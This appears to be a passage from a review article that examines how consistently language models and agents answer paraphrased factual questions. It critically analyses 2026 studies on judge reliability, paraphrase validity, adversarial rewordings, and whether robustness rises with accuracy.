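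Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent each judge the same prompt twice, because its answers can vary even at temperature zero. They then subtracted its agreement on the repeats from its agreement between wordings. In their factuality test, the judge decides whether a statement from TruthfulQA is true, without a reference answer. One pair of instructions uses the questions "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", so the test also measures how consistently a model answers reworded yes/no questions about facts.

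| Judge | Agreement between wordings | Agreement on repeats | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 85.2% | 91.2% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 88.8% | 93.0% | −4.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.2% | 99.6% | −4.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 88.4% | 99.8% | −11.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 95.2% | 100.0% | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.6% | 99.2% | −1.6 |

The average loss on this task was 5.7 points. Agreement between wordings rises by ten points from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, but agreement between repeats of the same wording rises by more than eight, so most of the apparent gain from size is a reduction in noise. The Llama models show a larger gain that noise can't explain, but they differ in version as well as size. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that noise can hide sensitivity to wording, as it may have done for OPT, so the smallest Qwen3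 model could be more sensitive than its difference of 6.0 points suggests.

None of this directly refutes *Flaw or Artifact?*. The study kept its judge prompt fixed while changing the tested model's template, so rewording the judge's instructions did not affect the results. An unstable judge would also tend to add variation between templates, and the study found very little. A lenient judge is a more serious concern, because one that accepted every answer would make any model look perfectly stable. Only a comparison with human graders can rule that out.

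### Agreement with human graders

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed closely with the students on most tasks. The kappa between the judge and the students' majority verdict was at least 0.98 on SimpleQA and the multiple-choice benchmarks. Agreement was much lower on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, but the students agreed equally poorly with one another there. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead changed each model's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge by at most 0.8 points.

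Later work finds that LLM graders are similarly reliable for short answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently graded 400 answers. The LLM grader's kappa was 0.97 with one of them and 0.93 with the other, compared with 0.95 between the two people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), two LLM graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.

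High agreement doesn't rule out errors that all the judges share. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that judges who see only the reference answers tend to give low scores to correct answers missing from the references. Using several judges doesn't remove this error. It can make a model look inconsistent if one wording leads to a reference answer and another leads to an equally good answer that isn't in the references.

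Small grading error rates also matter more as the number of wordings grows. Suppose a judge wrongly grades 1% of answers, independently of one another, and a model correctly answers 12 slightly different wordings of a question. The chance of at least one wrong grade is 11%, so about one in nine stable questions would look unstable, while average accuracy would be off by only one percentage point. A judge accurate enough for an ordinary benchmark may therefore be too inaccurate to measure agreement across many wordings.

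## Thirteen models on checked paraphrases of factual questions

Faghih and colleagues reword the questions themselves, whereas several of the other tests on instruction-tuned models changed only the text around the question. They check each new wording in several ways and use four LLM judges to reduce grading errors. Their 13 models include six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the results show the effect of size within a single family. On TruthfulQA, the larger Qwen3 models are far more accurate and somewhat more consistent. On SimpleQA, a model can look consistent just because it declines to answer or is nearly always wrong.

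### Making and checking the paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues took random samples of 1,129 questions from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA, as well as problems from two mathematics benchmarks. They produced the paraphrases in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several rewordings of each question. Some prompts suggested a change of structure, such as reordering the clauses, and others asked for a tone, such as formal or inquisitive.
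2. A program discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two.
3. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the rewording asked for exactly the same information, with no conditions added or removed.
4. An entailment model checked that each version followed from the other.

The tested models wrote free-form answers with deterministic decoding, and the judges graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four judges agreed on it, including both OpenAI judges. Because the judges read whole answers, rigid scoring is unlikely to explain much of the inconsistency.

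The results for TruthfulQA without long reasoning cover only 343 to 419 of the 511 questions, depending on the model, probably because the judges couldn't agree on the rest. If so, the missing answers would mostly be borderline, and leaving them out may make the models look more consistent than they are. GPT-4.1-mini's scores also need some caution, since it wrote and checked the paraphrases and helped grade the answers.

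*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four of the same models and found that, even with deterministic decoding, repeating a question in the same wording changed whether the answer was judged correct in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. With random sampling, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same TruthfulQA wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two different wordings. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

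### Model size on TruthfulQA

The table gives the results for Qwen3 on TruthfulQA without long reasoning, as percentages. The last column shows the share of questions whose answers receive at least two different grades.

| Qwen3 model | Single-wording accuracy | Strict accuracy | Any-wording accuracy | Questions whose grade changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 20.4 | 8.5 | 43.1 | 41.1 |
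| 1.7 billion | 16.9 | 7.0 | 37.4 | 39.2 |
| 4 billion | 35.7 | 16.9 | 63.0 | 47.4 |
| 8 billion | 47.4 | 31.9 | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| 14 billion | 62.6 | 41.2 | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| 32 billion | 65.2 | 44.1 | 75.5 | 25.8 |

As models grow from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 48 points, and the share of questions whose grade changes with the wording falls by 13 points. But this share is higher for the 4-billion model than for either of the smaller ones, and it barely changes between 14 and 32 billion.

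The paper isn't entirely consistent about these rates. It also reports them separately for questions a model got right and wrong in the original wording, and combining those figures gives about 50% for the 1.7-billion model and 35% for the 32-billion one. The higher figures may include the original wording in the comparison, while the lower ones compare only the paraphrases with each other. The improvement with size is about the same either way.

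Dividing strict accuracy by single-wording accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of right answers that stay right under every rewording. This share rises from 41% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 47% at 4 billion and 67% at 8 billion, but is only 68% at 32 billion. Accuracy rises by 18 points between 8 and 32 billion. The LLaMA models tested on the cleaned ParaRel, the smallest of which had 7 billion parameters, followed a similar pattern. Both tests suggest that above roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, a larger model gets more facts right, but each right answer is not much more likely to stay right when the question is reworded.

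OpenAI's models do better on this measure as they become more accurate. GPT-3.5 has 52.3% single-wording accuracy and 29.8% strict accuracy, so 57% of its right answers remain right when the questions are reworded. GPT-4.1 has 76.3% and 58.5%, so 77% of its right answers do. OpenAI doesn't publish these models' sizes and changed much else between them, so the improvement could come from better training as easily as from size.

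The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 has an accuracy of 16.9% on the original wording. Its accuracy is also 16.9% when each question is given its most common grade across the paraphrases, but the two grades differ on 23.1% of the questions. About a third of the answers that were correct in the original wording are no longer correct under the most common grade, a loss equal to 5.7% of all questions. Only 6.9% of the other answers become correct, but there are five times as many of these answers, so the gain is also 5.7% of all questions. On the remaining questions where the grades differ, about 12% of the total, the grade changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

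The 32-billion-parameter model correctly answers at least one paraphrase of 36% of the questions it missed in the original wording. Some of these correct answers are probably lucky guesses, because a question about a popular myth often has only two obvious answers, the myth and its denial. Faghih and colleagues also try to recover correct answers to missed questions by having models write their own paraphrases.

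### Long reasoning

Qwen3 models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Faghih and colleagues tested each size with and without this reasoning. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases.

| Qwen3 model | TruthfulQA accuracy, without / with reasoning | TruthfulQA grades that differ, without / with | SimpleQA grades that differ, without / with |
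|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 20.4 / 21.3 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 9.1 / 28.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.9 / 53.1 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 21.8 / 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 35.7 / 67.5 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 20.3 / 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 47.4 / 72.9 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 16.3 / 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 62.6 / 76.1 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 16.3 / 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 65.2 / 81.8 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 15.0 / 20.5 |

On TruthfulQA, reasoning improves both accuracy and consistency at every size. It raises the 32-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy from 44.1% to 69.8%, and about 85% of that model's right answers stay right under every rewording. This may be because the questions invite misconceptions, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to correct a familiar but false claim.

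On SimpleQA, reasoning makes the three largest models less consistent, and their accuracy stays at 5% or below. A model can't work out an obscure date or surname that it never learned. Reasoning does change how often a model attempts an answer. On the questions in their original wording, the 14-billion-parameter model declined to answer 25% without reasoning and 60% with it.

The paper concludes that reasoning improves accuracy and consistency, based on an average over all four benchmarks, two of which are mathematical. For factual questions, the benefit seems to depend on whether the model has something to reason from. Even on TruthfulQA, the size of the gain is uncertain, because the results with reasoning cover fewer questions (275 instead of 388 for the 32-billion-parameter model). If the missing questions were harder than average, the gain looks larger than it was.

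### Misleading stability on SimpleQA

SimpleQA's questions are so obscure that most of the tested models answer few of them correctly. The next table shows the percentage of each model's answers to the original wording that received each of the three grades.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Strict accuracy | Questions whose grade changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.9 | 3.2 | 95.9 | 0.3 | 4.2 |
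| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.7 | 79.9 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 50.0 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8 | 24.4 | 55.8 | 7.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.2 | 67.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 35.5 |

LLaMA-3.1 8B has the most stable grades of all 13 models because it declines to answer about 95% of the questions, however they are worded. All refusals get the same grade, so a model that refused every question would have perfect label agreement. LLaMA-3.1 answered only about ten questions correctly in their original wording, and its grade changed on six of those. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, but these results don't suggest that the model is unusually consistent on questions it can answer correctly.

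GPT-4.1's answers change grade more often than GPT-4.1-mini's, although GPT-4.1 is more than twice as accurate. The smaller model attempts nearly every question and gets 80% of them wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't change the grade. GPT-4.1's answers are spread more evenly over the three grades, so a change of answer is more likely to change the grade.

On questions that each model answered correctly in the original wording, GPT-4.1's grade changes less often than GPT-4.1-mini's (33.9% against 44.2%). It changes more often overall only because of the questions that weren't answered correctly at first, where the rates are 42.1% for GPT-4.1 and 22.6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1 is clearly the better choice for someone who wants a right answer that stays right when the question is reworded, because its strict accuracy is three times as high.

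The paper reports how often models switch between different wrong answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, but not on SimpleQA. When different wrong numbers count as different answers, the chance that answers to two randomly drawn wordings disagree rises from 0.23 to 0.42 for the smallest Qwen3 model, but only from 0.08 to 0.10 for GPT-4.1. Comparing only grades therefore misses much more inconsistency in the weaker model. It could also miss a lot for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, where most of that model's answers are wrong.

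Refusals can also make a model look less consistent than it is. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the questions in the original wording and an average of 63.6% across the paraphrases. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 54.4% and 65.1%. When a model gives the right name under one wording and declines under another, the user loses an answer but doesn't get conflicting ones. GPT-4o's 33.8% includes such cases, so it overstates how often the model contradicts itself.

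### Invalid paraphrases

Some of these changes could come from paraphrases that differ slightly in meaning from the original question. Five annotators judged about 1,250 pairs, and their judgments matched the automatic checks for 96.9% of the pairs from SimpleQA, 98.0% from TruthfulQA and 92.4% from GSM8K. Agreement is high for single pairs, but, as with grading errors, small error rates add up when each question has several wordings.

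The paper gives the average number of paraphrases only for GSM8K, where it is 8.44 per question. If every disagreement with the annotators was an invalid paraphrase, and these were spread independently over the questions, then 1 − 0.924^8.44, or 49%, of the GSM8K questions would have at least one. With the same number of paraphrases, 23% of SimpleQA questions and 16% of TruthfulQA questions would. The true shares are probably lower, because invalid paraphrases probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword. A slightly wrong paraphrase also often has the same answer as the original question. But GPT-4.1's grade changes on only 21.0% of the TruthfulQA questions, so invalid paraphrases could explain a noticeable part of those changes.

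Faghih and colleagues addressed this concern with a stricter check on GSM8K, in which GPT-5 also had to accept each paraphrase. This raised agreement with the annotators to about 97.7% and left an average of 7.30 paraphrases per question. By the same calculation, about 16% of the questions would now have an invalid paraphrase, a third as many as before. They then compared the grade in the original wording with the most common grade across the paraphrases. The share of questions on which the two grades differed hardly changed for weaker models, falling from 13.7% to 13.1% for LLaMA-3 8B and rising from 17.7% to 18.8% for the smallest Qwen3.

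They conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the check is. This is convincing for the weaker models, but the share fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 4.1% to 2.9% for the largest Qwen3, and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. These changes involve few questions, but they suggest that bad paraphrases account for a larger part of the inconsistency in more accurate models. If so, the original results understate how much consistency improves as models get better. Bad paraphrases probably affect strict accuracy more than this measure, which depends on the most common grade, because a single bad paraphrase rarely changes that grade.

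The researchers didn't repeat the stricter check on the factual benchmarks. They had less reason to, because agreement with the annotators was already about as high there as it was on GSM8K after the extra filtering.

### Wordings chosen to break correct answers

Averages over ordinary paraphrases don't show how a model performs under the worst wording that someone might use. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, train a paraphrase generator to find such wordings. They start with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the generation before Qwen3, and about 7,000 questions that this same model answers correctly. The generator writes several paraphrases of each question and learns from rewards in two stages:

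1. It receives a reward for each paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3, acting as the judge, considers equivalent to the original, and a further reward if the paraphrase differs from the others in its group.
2. It then receives rewards only for equivalent paraphrases that lead Qwen2.5-3B to an answer that doesn't fully match the reference, with more for a clearly wrong answer than for a near miss.

The researchers test each of the other models on the questions it answers correctly in the original wording. The table gives the percentage of these questions that the model gets wrong in one new paraphrase, then the percentage it gets wrong in at least one of five. SimpleQuestions is a large set of questions about single facts, and the training questions also come from it.

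| Model | SimpleQuestions, one / worst of five | PopQA, one / worst of five | TruthfulQA, one / worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 86.7 | 37.6 / 82.2 | 48.0 / 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8 / 73.7 | 37.3 / 81.5 | 45.5 / 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6 / 71.2 | 38.1 / 81.9 | 48.4 / 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 60.8 | 41.7 / 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1 / 50.3 | 49.8 / 65.4 | 41.9 / 55.2 |
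| GPT-5 | 9.9 / 26.0 | 8.3 / 17.6 | 6.2 / 14.6 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in size makes a clear difference only on SimpleQuestions. Even there, the smallest model may do badly because the generator learned to defeat it specifically. Size helps more against a weaker generator with 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B failed on at least one in five of that generator's paraphrases for 83.3% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 73.1% for the 7B model and 68.2% for the 32B model. So whether larger models look more robust can depend on how hard the paraphrases are.

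Models can also rank differently on average than in the worst case. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than any of the three Qwen2.5 models, but on PopQA it does worse than all of them with a single paraphrase and considerably better in the worst of five. DeepSeek-V3's errors are concentrated on certain questions. If each TruthfulQA paraphrase independently had a 41.7% chance of breaking the answer, five of them would break 93% of the questions, but they actually break 54.2%. In the worst case, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, does better than DeepSeek-V3 only on SimpleQuestions, by about one point. GPT-5 does far better than the others on every measure.

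These failure rates are much higher than one would expect from everyday paraphrases. The generator's prompt calls for "confusing stylistic patterns" and lists double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as options. The prompt may matter more than the training. Before training, 64.7% of the generator's TruthfulQA paraphrases kept the meaning, and a single attempt turned 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's right answers wrong. After training, the figures were 87.5% and 45.5%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a failure rate per valid paraphrase of roughly 47% before training and 52% after. DeepSeek-V3, with the same prompt and no special training, also reaches 52%. The training seems to have mainly taught the small generator to preserve meaning, rather than to find much harder wordings.

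The test also starts only with questions that the model got right, so it counts the answers that rewording makes wrong but not the ones it corrects. Some failures are non-answers rather than false statements. In one published example, the model replaces the correct answer "spanish" with "unknown". In *PROOF* (2026), a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, the worst formulation made models lose between 9% and 79% of their right answers across 18 model deployments. Many of those answers turned into refusals or a claim that no option was correct. Some of *PROOF*'s formulations include false hints, however, so they aren't pure paraphrases.

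Invalid paraphrases are a more serious problem for the GPT-5 results. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the generator's TruthfulQA paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% of a smaller sample. If the annotators would also reject everything that DeepSeek-V3 rejected, about 5% of the paraphrases it accepted are invalid. With five attempts, around one question in five would have at least one of these invalid paraphrases. GPT-5 fails on 14.6% of the TruthfulQA questions in the worst case, so invalid paraphrases could in principle account for most of its failures, but they can't explain Qwen2.5-32B's 87% failure rate.

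Yu and colleagues looked for features that separate harmful paraphrases from harmless ones. On SimpleQuestions, the two kinds were very similar in length and grammatical complexity, so these features aren't enough to explain why a model fails. They did not identify what makes a particular wording harmful.

### Models released in 2026

GPT-5 came out in 2025, and no study appears to have measured how consistently a model released in 2026 answers paraphrased factual questions in its own words. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the closest result, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the model only had to judge whether statements were true.

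Other studies reword prompts for recent models but don't measure how consistently the models answer factual questions. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scores of 77 and 74 out of 100 for correctness on reworded questions. It doesn't report how often their answers to different wordings agree. *AlienBench* (2026) rewords a prompt for GPT-6 Astra, but the prompt asks for an imaginary creature and has no right answer.

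*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) is closer to the subject because it asks simple factual questions and rewords the instruction about answer length. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au" under one instruction and only "Au" under another. The second answer missed the required length but gave the same fact. The study scores only whether the model follows the instruction, so it doesn't measure how often the facts change.

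*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) does reword the questions themselves. It asks the two models 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, each 30 times in its original form and in five rephrased forms. The answers were highly consistent overall, though less so for some phrasings. But the study measures consistency by the similarity of vectors computed from the answers, and two long answers can have very similar vectors even if they give different figures for the same fact.

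## Two 2026 tests of whether robustness follows accuracy

Models' sensitivity to wording might disappear without any special effort as they become more accurate. Two groups tested versions of this idea in 2026 and drew opposite conclusions. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera et al., 2026) argues that a model becomes robust to superficial changes once it has mastered a task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) concludes that two years of rapid gains in capability have produced only small gains in reliability.

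The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mostly compare easy tasks with hard ones, while Rabanser and colleagues include several kinds of reliability unrelated to rewording.

### The mastery argument

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues point out that most studies of robustness use difficult benchmarks, on which models still make many mistakes. They reason that if a question is easy enough for a model, it should be easy however someone presents it. A model that looks brittle on graduate-level science could then be robust on simpler tasks, and its brittleness would reflect the difficulty of the task more than a general weakness in the model.

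They tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. They ran every example in all 24 combinations of two prompt templates, two or four solved examples in the prompt, two sampling temperatures (0.2 and 0.6) and three levels of noise. The prompt either had no noise, had its spaces replaced with something else, such as tabs, or had random strings added at the beginning and end. An example counts as robust only if the model gives the same answer in all 24 configurations, whether or not that answer is right. This measure extends all-wordings agreement to changes other than wording.

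| Dataset | Task | Average accuracy | Range over the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 97% | 95–97% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 92% | 88–94% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 76% | 70–84% |
| RewardBench | Which reply is better? | 73% | 67–78% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 61% | 50–80% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 45% | 34–68% |

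Agreement rises with accuracy. On IMDB, where accuracy is 95–97%, agreement is 81–94%. Across all combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in agreement, and each extra point of accuracy is associated with 1.05 extra points of agreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that very high accuracy on a task is a good sign that a model will also be consistent on it. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, since robustness should improve as models master more tasks.

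The 92.4% comes mainly from differences between datasets. The published accuracies imply that about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between the six datasets, and only 13% between models on the same dataset. The regression is therefore good evidence that models are more consistent on sentiment analysis than on graduate-level science, but much weaker evidence that a more accurate model will be more consistent on the same questions. The second comparison is the one that matters when someone replaces an old model with a new one.

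The two easiest datasets, IMDB and BoolQ, also have only two possible answers, which makes agreement by chance more likely. This may explain some of their extra agreement.

### The random baseline

High accuracy alone produces some agreement, because a model that is almost always right will usually give the same right answer each time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a random baseline to show that the models they tested are more consistent than accuracy alone would make them. They calculate it as if a model had the same chance of being right on every example and in every configuration, independently of the others. At 95% accuracy, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. With the models' exact accuracies on IMDB, the baseline is 33–54%, well below the observed 81–94%. Observed agreement exceeds the baseline by an average of 43.4 points on IMDB and 62.9 points on BoolQ.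 On the other four datasets, the baseline is practically zero.

This baseline wrongly treats every example as equally hard. A review that says "I loved every minute" is easier to classify than a sarcastic one, so a model will tend to make more errors on the sarcastic one. The next table shows four imaginary models, each 95% accurate on questions with two possible answers.

| How the errors are distributed | Agreement over 24 configurations |
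|---|---|
| Each answer to each question has a 5% chance of being wrong | 29% |
| 80% of questions are always right, and the rest are right three-quarters of the time | 80% |
| 90% of questions are always right, and the rest are coin flips | 90% |
| 95% of questions are always right, and the rest are always wrong | 100% |

The last three models all beat the baseline by a wide margin, but none of them is especially robust to rewording. On the questions they haven't mastered, the second and third vary their answers as much as random answering with the same accuracy would. Agreement of 81–94% on IMDB would be expected from a model that found 6–19% of the reviews hard enough to make occasional mistakes on and the rest easy. So a model may beat the baseline only because some items are harder than others.

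Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' per-example results fit this explanation. They find that the amount each example's scores vary has a long-tailed distribution on datasets with high accuracy and a flatter one on harder datasets.

This is consistent with the mastery argument, which in a sense predicts such a pattern, since an easy question is supposed to stay easy in every configuration. But it makes the argument less surprising. If accuracy rises because more questions have become easy, agreement will rise too, and robustness need not emerge as a separate property. A better baseline would estimate each question's error rate from repeated runs of a single configuration. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran each configuration once, at temperatures above zero, so some of the disagreement they measured is probably sampling noise.

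### Different agreement at the same accuracy

The clearest exception to the trend in the study's own data is OpenAI's pair of open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. On BoolQ, both are roughly 94% accurate, within about a point of each other, but the larger model gives the same answer in all configurations for 78% of the questions and the smaller one for 56%. On MMLU, the larger model's accuracy is 6 points higher and its agreement about 40 points higher. The regression would predict agreement gaps of about 1 point on BoolQ and 6 points on MMLU.

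With 100 questions and 24 configurations, an accuracy of 94% means about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400. The two models made about the same number of errors on BoolQ, but the larger model's answers changed on 22 questions and the smaller model's on 44, so the smaller model's errors were spread over twice as many questions. Average accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

The smaller model seems to be the unusual one. The nine models' agreement on BoolQ averages 62.9 points above a baseline of about 15%, which puts it near 78%, the same as for gpt-oss-120b. One outlier among nine models supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that differences between models matter less than differences between tasks. But the outlier also shows that 94% accuracy doesn't guarantee high agreement.

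Ashury-Tahan and colleagues find further evidence that robustness follows accuracy in ToRR, a benchmark of ten datasets of questions about tables. They define robustness as 1 minus the average gap between a model's best and worst score on the same example. Across the datasets, robustness and performance have a correlation of 0.91. On one of them, WikiTableQuestions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 80% on performance and 67% on robustness, and the 70-billion version scores 91% and 76%. The 405-billion version is no better on either measure (90% and 76%), so on this dataset robustness rises and levels off with accuracy.

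The pattern differs on FinQA, which asks about financial reports. The smallest Llama 3.1 scores only 4% on performance but has the highest robustness of the 14 models, at 63%. ToRR compares scores rather than answers, so a model that nearly always fails looks consistent, as Llama 3.1 did when it declined almost every question on SimpleQA. In the published FinQA scores, the correlation between performance and robustness is about −0.1 with the smallest Llama 3.1 and about 0.6 without it. The relation can therefore reverse among the lowest-scoring models when the measure counts consistent failure as robustness.

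### Reliability of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University study agents rather than models that answer a single prompt. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take several steps, such as searching the web, running code or changing a database. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks.

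GAIA has 165 questions with short, checkable answers, which an agent can find by browsing, reading files and combining several pieces of information. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service worker and talks to a simulated customer. It succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the right state, for example with the correct flight booked. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had verified, because nearly half of the original 50 contained errors.

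They define reliability by analogy with engineering fields such as aviation, and divide it into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, tool failures and changes in data formats.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is whether it avoids breaking rules and causing harm.

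The overall reliability score averages the first three. In Princeton's *Benchmark*, the online table of GAIA results, this score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85, while the agents' accuracies range from 12.9% to 79.2%. The score varies so little partly because Rabanser and colleagues wanted metrics that don't depend on accuracy, so an agent can earn a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.84, as high as any other agent's.

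### Prompt robustness as a ratio of accuracies

Only one of the twelve metrics measures the effect of rewording. GPT-4o writes five paraphrases of each task, and the agent attempts them all. Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds on 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the reworded ones scores 0.90.

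The paraphrases imitate hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase of it reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Another asks directly for the population of Paris, which makes the task easier by removing a reasoning step. In a setting that the main results don't use, a paraphrase of a booking request changes "3 checked bags" to three bags in total, which could change the right booking. Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep the meaning but describe no check that it did, so invalid paraphrases probably affect these scores more than they affect those of Faghih and colleagues.

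A ratio of accuracies also does not reflect changes that offset each other. If an agent succeeds on one half of the tasks in their original wording and only on the other half after rewording, it scores a perfect 1, although every outcome has changed. One of the small Qwen3 models showed offsetting changes on TruthfulQA.

Because the prompt score divides by the original accuracy, it can make a small loss look large. The least accurate agent on GAIA has the lowest prompt score, 0.66, but its accuracy drops only about 4 percentage points, from 12.9% to 8.5%. An agent with 68.5% accuracy and a better score of 0.77 loses about 16 points. The second agent is less sensitive to wording when measured by the share of successes lost, but more sensitive when measured by the number of tasks lost.

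The cap at 1 hides cases in which an agent does better on the paraphrases. It also biases the average slightly downward. Even if rewording had no effect, some agents would by chance score a little above their original accuracy and others a little below. The cap lowers the first group's scores to 1 but leaves the second group's unchanged, so the average would wrongly suggest that rewording reduces accuracy.

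### Scores by model, size and release date

The next table gives prompt robustness on τ-bench for six models, in order of release. The results for GPT-5.5, in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku come from the final edition of the study. The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, for GPT-5.2 with its highest level of reasoning, and for o1, in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, come from an earlier edition with 13 agents. "Efficient" models are the small, cheap ones.

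| Model | Released | Type | Accuracy | Prompt robustness | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Efficient | 20.5% | 1.00 | Final |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | Efficient | 42.3% | 0.74 | Earlier |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 72.3% | 0.85 | Earlier |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Frontier | 60.3% | 0.87 | Final |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning | December 2025 | Reasoning | 67.7% | 0.89 | Earlier |
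| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Frontier | 79.5% | 1.00 | Final |

Newer models score higher, except that Claude 3 Haiku ties GPT-5.5 with a perfect score. Claude 3 Haiku fails about four tasks in five, so it had few successes to lose, and its score doesn't show that it understands reworded requests particularly well.

These scores are uncertain because they come from a small number of attempts. GPT-5.2's figures are consistent with 47 successes in 78 attempts at the original tasks and 41 in 78 at the reworded ones, which would mean three attempts per task rather than the five the paper describes. A difference of six successes could easily be partly due to luck.

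Scores vary more on GAIA, from 0.66 to 1.00, and GPT-5.5 falls to 0.91. In an earlier edition, Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, o1 scored 0.60. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording does less harm on τ-bench because there are only a few sensible ways to change a booking. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and move further from the answer with every step.

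The seven GAIA agents with more than 50% accuracy have an average prompt score of 0.86, and the other eight average 0.78. But across all 15 agents, accuracy explains only about 17% of the variance in prompt robustness. This isn't directly comparable to the 92.4% that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report, because the 17% comes from comparing agents on a single benchmark, with a noisier measure and no task that most of the agents have mastered.

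The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so size can be compared only through a rough division into efficient and larger models. On that basis, Rabanser and colleagues find that robustness generally improves with size. They also find modest improvements in prompt robustness in the latest frontier models, and name robustness on GAIA as one of the few areas where reliability has clearly improved over time. Their results on rewording are therefore more favourable to newer models than the headline about lagging reliability suggests.

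### Repeated identical runs

Much of the bad news comes from consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues measure without changing the wording. They have an agent attempt each task several times and calculate the share *p* of attempts that succeed. The task's outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if three times out of five.

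Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, but outcomes still varied, because rounding errors and the load on a provider's servers can change a model's output. The τ-bench consistency scores are 0.83 for GPT-5.5, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.76 for Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent made three attempts per task, these scores correspond to both successes and failures on 5, 6 and 7 of the 26 tasks, respectively. GPT-5.5 is almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but only slightly more consistent between runs. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

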